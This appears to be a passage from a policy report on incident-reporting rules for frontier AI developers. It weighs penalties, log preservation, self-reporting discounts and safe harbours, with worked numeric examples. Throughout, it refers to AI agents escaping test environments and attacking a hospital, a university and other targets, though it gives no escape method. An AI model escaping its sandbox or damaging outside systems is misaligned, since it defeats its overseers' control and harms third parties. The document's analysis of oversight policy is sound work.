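Penalties can encourage silence if they are paid to the people who were misled. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, a working paper by Dye (2015), considers a seller who must compensate buyers if they discover that he hid bad news about an asset. Over a wide range of conditions, higher damages make the seller disclose less often. Buyers expect some compensation if he has hidden something, so they pay more for an asset he says nothing about. The higher price makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect, because it doesn't improve the regulator's opinion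 of a silent developer.

Managers also volunteer more bad news than these models can explain, according to research on company forecasts that Smith cites. He suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they disclose too late. A frontier developer deals with the same regulators for years, so its reputation could matter a great deal. But it can look forthcoming by disclosing moderately bad incidents while hiding the worst.

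### Whether people are suspicious enough of silence

Unravelling depends on how people interpret silence, which researchers can test in a laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet. A receiver then chose an action in response.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the process stopped short of full disclosure. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

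Suppose, in the example with scores from 0 to 1, that no developer ever loses its records. A fully suspicious regulator would then see almost everything. If the regulator instead gives silent developers a score of 0.3, every developer with a lower score will hide its records. Those developers have an average score of only 0.15, so the regulator's estimate is twice as high as it should be. Preserving every record would not solve this problem, because the regulator still would not know how bad the hidden ones were.

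Professional investigators may be more suspicious than players in a game, but they get little of the feedback that Jin and colleagues found important. Serious AI incidents are still fairly rare, and a regulator that accepts a developer's silence usually doesn't find out what the developer was hiding. The regulator could create its own feedback by fully investigating a few randomly chosen silent developers and comparing the results with its estimates.

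### A lower price for reporting

So far, developers have disclosed records to improve a regulator's opinion of them. A regulator can also offer a lower penalty to companies that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be.

Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay a fine of 100. Its expected fine is 10. If the regulator charges just under 10 to any company that reports itself, reporting is slightly cheaper than silence. Breaking the rule still costs a company almost as much as before, so the lower fine for reporting barely weakens deterrence.

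Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have broken the rule. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 100 companies at random, catches about 20 offenders and collects about 2,000 in fines. With the discount, all 200 offenders report themselves and together pay just under 2,000. The regulator can then inspect 80 of the remaining 800 companies, which keeps the chance of inspection at 10%.

Kaplow and Shavell emphasise that self-reporting saves on inspections and lets companies pay a known amount instead of risking a large fine. For a regulator trying to prevent the next AI incident, the information is probably worth more, because the regulator learns about 200 violations instead of 20. The model also applies to accidents. For example, a company can take precautions against a chemical leak and report one if it happens anyway.

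The right discount for confessing depends on how much the regulator already knows. If it knows that someone's agents attacked a hospital but has only a 5% chance of identifying the developer, it should charge a developer that confesses just under 5% of the full penalty. If it has traced the attack to one company's servers and has an 80% chance of proving the case, it should charge just under 80%.

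The discount for self-reporting cannot replace enforcement, as the EPA's experience with inspected factories also suggests. If the regulator had no chance of catching violators, it could not fine firms that report themselves, because they would stay silent instead, and breaking the rules would cost them nothing.

Kaplow and Shavell offer several reasons why companies still fail to report. The discount may be too small, managers may underestimate the fine or the chance of detection, or they may not realise they have broken a rule. Some companies also know they are unlikely to get caught. An AI developer can lower its own chance of getting caught by keeping fewer logs.

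### When the developer keeps fewer logs

Suppose the 10% is the chance of an inspection, and an inspector with full logs always finds the incident. If the developer keeps only a few logs, the inspector finds it one time in five. The chance of detection then falls to 2% and the expected fine to 2, so the developer will not pay almost 10 to report.

The regulator could cut its charge to just under 2. Developers would report again, but breaking the rules would cost only a fifth as much as before. To restore the original deterrence, the regulator would have to raise the fine from 100 to 500, which might be more than the law allows.

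A regulator would do better to penalise missing logs, because an inspector can see that logs are missing without knowing what they would have shown. With a 10% chance of inspection, a fine of 80 for missing logs adds 8 to the expected cost of silence, raising it from 2 back to 10.

A much smaller fine is enough if the developer must decide what to log before it knows whether a test will go wrong. If one test in ten leads to an incident, keeping fewer logs saves the developer an average of 0.8 per test, which a fine of 8 per incident would cancel out. But a developer that can delete its logs after an incident already knows it has something to hide, so the regulator needs the larger fine to deter it. Copying logs automatically to a system that the developer cannot alter would stop it from destroying the evidence after an incident.

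### When a report leads to a lawsuit

A regulator can reduce its own penalty but usually cannot stop a victim from suing. Suppose the incident cost the hospital 40 and the developer keeps full logs. If the developer stays silent, the hospital can sue only if an inspection reveals who was responsible. Silence therefore carries a 10% chance of paying 140 (the penalty of 100 plus the hospital's 40), an expected cost of 14. If every report leads to a successful lawsuit, reporting costs the developer 40 even when the regulator charges nothing.

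To get a report, the regulator would have to pay the developer more than 26 or raise the fine for silence above 360. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that rewards could improve their scheme in theory, but regulators rarely offer them, and few voters would want to pay a company for admitting that its agents had attacked a hospital.

A use restriction might solve the problem more cheaply. If it cut the chance of a successful lawsuit after a report to 30%, the lawsuit would cost the developer 12 on average. The developer would then still prefer to report if the regulator charged 1.

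| Developer's situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs, no victim | 10 | Just under 10 | Yes |
| Few logs, no victim | 2 | Just under 10 | No |
| Full logs, certain lawsuit after a report, no charge | 14 | 40 | No |
| Full logs, 30% chance of a lawsuit after a report, charge of 1 | 14 | 13 | Yes |
| Few logs, 30% chance of a lawsuit after a report, charge of 1 | 2.8 | 13 | No |

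The hospital would benefit from this use restriction even though it makes the developer harder to sue. The hospital would recover its losses 30% of the time, compared with 10% if the developer stayed silent. Complete immunity from lawsuits would also persuade the developer to report, but the hospital would then recover nothing.

The compromise fails if the developer can keep fewer logs without a penalty. Silence then costs it only 2.8, so even if the regulator charged nothing, the developer would report only if the chance of a successful lawsuit afterwards were below 7%. The hospital would be worse off than if there were no safe harbour and developers kept full logs but stayed silent.

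## Whether these limits suit frontier AI developers

The arguments for limiting disclosure come from lawsuits, factories and aviation, where outsiders can often find out what happened by other means. Each argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for a company whose AI agents have escaped from a test.

### The case for proportionate reporting

Developers and their trade bodies argue roughly as follows:

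1. Just after a company discovers an incident, the staff who can explain it are the same people who have to stop it, so reporting slows the response.
2. Regulators are short of staff too, and trivial reports distract them from serious ones.
3. Somebody can judge in advance which events and records are worth the trouble.
4. The law should therefore demand a report or a record only where its likely value justifies the burden.

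The premise about staff time is true of long reports. The Frontier Model Forum calls incident response "resource-intensive", but says companies cope better if they have rehearsed it. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it had incident response programmes for key parts of its operations. A company with such a programme can spare the time for a short notice. If ten people work 12 hours a day on an incident for three days, they spend 360 hours on it. Two people who each spend an hour on a notice use about 0.6% of that time. A full analysis of causes might take hundreds of hours, so it should wait.

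Some companies want the notice to wait as well. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, complained in 2025 that the federal law on reporting cyberattacks was creating too much paperwork, according to Computer Weekly's *US trade body calls on Washington to cut cyber red tape*. The council proposed that companies report only verified, significant incidents, within 72 hours of confirming them, according to SC Media's *Tech industry pushes White House to use AI cyber defenses*. The proposal was meant for cyberattacks. If it were applied to incidents involving an AI developer's own agents, the company could postpone its report for as long as it kept investigating.

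Whether an agency overlooks serious reports among minor ones depends on its budget and how it sorts the reports. NASA receives about 12,000 aviation reports a month and cannot analyse them all in depth. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the federal practices of October 2026 recommend that developers score incidents by severity. If developers put the score on each notice, an agency could read the most serious ones first. It would still have to check some of the low-scored notices, because developers assign the scores themselves.

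So far, the state laws seem more likely to miss important incidents than to collect too many trivial ones. Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

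*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) gives a reason to accept heavier burdens, because it places frontier AI development among "security-critical" sectors, such as civilian nuclear power and aviation, where a failure could threaten national security. But the proposal covers only incidents that occur after a model is deployed, so it would do little about prototypes like the one behind most of the July agents.

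The premise that somebody can judge the value of records in advance is the weakest, because only the developer knows what its logs contain. A defender of proportionality can reply that this judgment can wait until after the emergency. The law could let a developer postpone everything except a short notice and urgent warnings for, say, 14 days, provided it stopped deleting records. The developer and the regulator could then argue about which records to hand over after somebody had sampled the logs. This would save staff time when it is scarcest, but it would not reduce the total work by much, and a developer with a new incident every week would soon have a backlog. Proportionality is therefore a good reason to delay and shorten reports, but a poor reason to leave an event unreported or to delete its logs.

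### The case for excusing accidental loss

The argument for leniency towards companies that lose records by accident has a moral part and a practical part:

1. A company that took reasonable care is not to blame if records disappear anyway.
2. It is unfair to make a company suffer for something that was not its fault.
3. Companies that suffer for losing records will keep fewer of them.
4. The law should therefore excuse accidental loss.

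Almost everyone would accept the first premise, but it covers fewer cases than people tend to assume. A company that forgets to switch off automatic deletion loses its logs by accident in the ordinary sense, but it has not taken reasonable care. Federal courts still spare careless companies the harshest sanctions, but trade investigators do not.

The fairness argument is right about fines but less convincing for other consequences. When the logs of a dangerous test vanish, the regulator still has to decide whether the developer may run the test again. Requiring the developer to repeat it under supervision, with proper logging, is a burden but does not imply wrongdoing. Somebody has to bear the uncertainty left by the missing logs, and the developer could have reduced it cheaply. On the earlier estimate, a second copy of the messages, transcripts and system logs from an incident the size of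 the July attack would cost about $1,920 a year.

The practical premise holds only where recording is optional, so the remedy is to specify which logs developers must create. GovAI recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents.

Even with a logging rule, a developer that destroyed evidence can claim it was an accident, and a regulator will struggle to prove otherwise. Suppose logs are missing in 100 cases, 80 by accident and 20 deliberately, and all 100 developers claim an accident. If the regulator has to prove intent and does so in only 5 of the 20 deliberate cases, the other 15 developers that destroyed evidence go unpunished.

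Now suppose that developers must instead prove they lost the records by accident. If 90% of the honest ones succeed and 10% of the dishonest ones fake the proof, only two that destroyed evidence escape, but eight honest developers fail. The change catches 13 more culprits, but also eight innocent companies.

That trade-off would be intolerable if the eight went to prison or paid ruinous fines, but it seems well worth making if they only have to repeat a test. The government should therefore have to prove intent before it punishes anyone, but a developer that wants the regulator to overlook a gap in its records should have to prove the loss was accidental.

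The 90% is a guess, but most accidents in computer systems leave traces, such as an alert from the storage system, a repair ticket, or unrelated files lost from the same disk. Employees may also know what happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that extending whistleblower protections at AI companies to contractors may strengthen accountability, but at a greater cost, because developers may need extra reporting channels. For lost records, the expense could be worthwhile, because where a contractor runs the storage, its staff may be the only outsiders who know whether somebody ordered a deletion.

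### The case for protecting candid reports

The argument for a safe harbour runs like this:

1. A candid report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence that they would not otherwise have.
2. Developers that expect this will report less frankly, later or not at all.
3. The public loses more from their silence than victims lose if the law keeps reports out of court.
4. The law should therefore protect reports.

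*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the details most useful for preventing the next incident, such as what engineers knew at the time, could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Details in the report matter less as proof if a victim can get the same facts from the developer's logs and staff messages.

The legal risk is real but easy to exaggerate. On November 5, 2026, the US Justice Department announced a task force on AI whose work will include writing guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it aims to prevent misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer that honestly reports an escape does not look like a priority. Private lawsuits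 are probably the greater worry. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

The theory that fear of liability makes companies less candid is persuasive, but there is little evidence for it from AI. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the value of shared information "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties or lawsuits, but it was describing voluntary exchanges, where a nervous company can say nothing. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Fear of liability could explain these delays, but so could poor monitoring, which a safe harbour would not fix.

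GovAI sensibly recommends only a pilot of safe harbours. To test it, independent investigators could look into each serious incident and count how many of the important facts they found were already in the developer's report. If protected reports contained no more of those facts than unprotected ones, the protection would have achieved little.

The third premise attracts the most opposition. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, urge Congress not to repeat what they consider the mistake of Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. They credit the law with helping to create the modern internet but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats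 liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other requirements.

These critics object to immunity from lawsuits, a much bigger concession than keeping one document out of court. Even some supporters of liability protection would not extend it to an incident like the July attack. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbour for developers when users misuse their models, but keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

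A use restriction can still harm victims by denying them evidence. Suppose a developer reports in January that a faulty gateway let its agents out. In June the same gateway fails again, and the agents damage a hospital's records. The January report may be the best proof that the developer knew about the fault, but a permanent use restriction would stop the hospital from using it. Congress could prevent this by letting victims use an old report to show that the developer already knew of a fault when it recurred. This exception would not hurt a developer that repaired the gateway in January.

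Protecting incident reports also disadvantages people who never sue. Hoefer hopes the reports will help insurers price risk and help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones, but neither can learn from reports they never see. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues that confidential AI reports must lead to public lessons if the system is to win broader legitimacy. A regulator could publish an account of each serious incident with the secrets removed. Readers would often guess which developer was involved, and the developer would have to accept some embarrassment in return for protection in court.

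The US government has moved from threats towards incentives since the White House's warnings in October. At a meeting on November 12, officials of its Super Intelligence Force asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, according to a Bloomberg account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

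It is unclear who would benefit from the requested relief. Shorouk News says the aim is to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, and CNA similarly refers to providers of critical infrastructure. If Geller and CNA are right, a hospital attacked by an escaped agent would get relief, but the agent's developer would not. Either way, the request concerns enforcement by agencies, so it would probably not stop a victim from suing.

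### Six separate design choices

Legislators can adopt any of the following rules without the others, although some work much better together.

| Choice | Main cost | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve broadly but disclose in stages | Storage, and a slower investigation | Regulators, and developers in the middle of an emergency |
| Make the developer prove that a loss was accidental | Some honest developers will fail | Regulators, and developers with well-documented storage |
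| Protect only developers that report promptly and meet a logging standard | A developer that misses a condition loses its reason to report | Developers that can afford good monitoring |
| Protect the report but not the facts | Victims must pay to establish the facts again | Developers, and victims who would otherwise never learn who harmed them |
| Exclude deliberate and repeated conduct | Arguments over what counts as deliberate | Victims, and developers that repair their faults |
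| Let an independent examiner inspect material too sensitive to hand over | Fees, delay and reliance on the examiner's judgement | Developers with trade secrets, and regulators without expert staff |

If a developer loses all its protection by missing a 72-hour deadline, it has no more reason to report on the fourth day than a month later, and may decide to say nothing. The protection should instead shrink gradually as the delay grows. The logging standard should be stricter about timing, because letting developers start logging after something has gone wrong would defeat the standard's purpose.

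"Deliberate" also needs a narrow meaning. If it included every manager who ran a test despite a warning, developers would leave warnings out of their reports. A better definition would cover only a developer that meant its agents to break in or that tried to hide the incident. "Repeated" is easier to define and could mean that the same safeguard failed twice within three years.

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses the questions as well as who pays. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and submit to regular review by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill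 to US lawmakers*. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Six companies have also agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, under their voluntary accord with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors will monitor model safety for the companies that hire them, but after an incident a regulator needs someone who will answer its own questions. GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not currently require such investigations either.

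### One late report under three regimes

Imagine that on February 20 an engineer at an AI developer warns that the network gateway might let agents out of their test environment, but her manager runs the test anyway. On March 1 an agent escapes and copies staff records from a university, which loses $3 million as a result. The developer's monitoring detects the escape on March 10. On March 20 a deletion schedule that nobody thought to suspend erases a third of the logs, including everything from before March 1. The developer reports the incident on March 30, 20 days after detecting it.

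A strict regime requires a report within 72 hours and then every log and message. The developer pays $1 million for each day of delay and $10 million for missing logs, whatever the reason, and anyone can use its report in court. The regulator receives a great deal of material but may not have the staff to read it, and the report is brief because the developer's lawyers expect the university to quote it in court. The developer owes $17 million for the delay, $10 million for the logs and $3 million to the university.

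Under a regime modelled on court discovery, the developer's report is voluntary. The regulator must request records, and the developer can object that producing them would cost too much. If the regulator doesn't ask for staff messages from February, it may never learn of the engineer's warning. From March 10 the developer should have expected a lawsuit, so it was careless to let the logs expire, but nobody may presume that the logs were unfavourable to it without proof that it lost them intentionally. The developer owes the university $3 million.

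The conditional regime combines the six choices. The first notice is due within 72 hours, but a developer that comes forward before anyone exposes it pays only $200,000 for each day of delay, or $3.4 million in this case. Its report cannot be used as evidence in court. Without the report, the university has a 50% chance of proving its case from the logs and messages, so the claim costs the developer $1.5 million on average.

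The developer cannot show that it took care to preserve the missing logs, so the regulator presumes that agents had also escaped before March 1. It halts similar tests until the developer repeats this one with full logging, which costs $4 million. An independent examiner reads the surviving logs on the developer's premises, because they contain the university's passwords and details of the model's training. The examiner finds that other agents probed the same gateway in nine later runs.

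| | Strict | Court discovery | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator learns about the warning of February 20 | All of it, if staff find the message | Nothing, unless it asks for earlier messages | All of it, because the developer must point out important facts |
| How it treats the missing third | Fines the developer | Makes no presumption without proof of intent | Presumes earlier escapes until a new test suggests otherwise |
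| What the university can use | Report, logs and messages | Report, and any records that are proportionate | Logs and messages |
| Developer's expected cost of reporting on March 30 | $30 million | $3 million | $8.9 million |
| Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper than silence | 57% | Never cheaper | 17% |

On the last row's assumptions, a developer that stays silent and is then exposed pays $53 million under the strict and conditional regimes: $40 million for failing to report, $10 million for the logs and $3 million to the university. Under court discovery it would pay only the $3 million, so it would gain nothing by coming forward unless it cared about its reputation.

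The strict regime works well at first. On March 13, with every log intact, reporting would cost the developer $3 million, so it should report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 6%. By March 30, the penalties for delay and lost logs have made silence the better choice for the developer in many cases. To secure a late report as reliably as the conditional regime does, a legislature using the strict regime would have to raise the total penalty for silence to about $179 million.

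The university could prefer either regime, depending on the chance of exposure. If the chance is 30%, the developer stays silent under the strict regime, and the university recovers $900,000 on average, compared with $1.5 million under the conditional one. If the chance is 70%, the developer reports under both, and the use restriction costs the university $1.5 million. A safe harbour is therefore hardest to justify for incidents that outsiders would probably discover anyway, such as a noisy attack on a company with good logs, and easiest for those that stay inside the developer's systems.

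Finally, suppose the same gateway had also failed eight months earlier. If the conditional regime responds by letting the university use the new report, which makes the university certain to win, reporting costs the developer $10.4 million, and the developer should still report if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If the regime also withdraws the lower daily fine, the cost rises to $24 million and the threshold to 45%. Legislators who want to be tough on repeat offenders would do better to let victims use the offenders' reports than to withdraw the lower fine.
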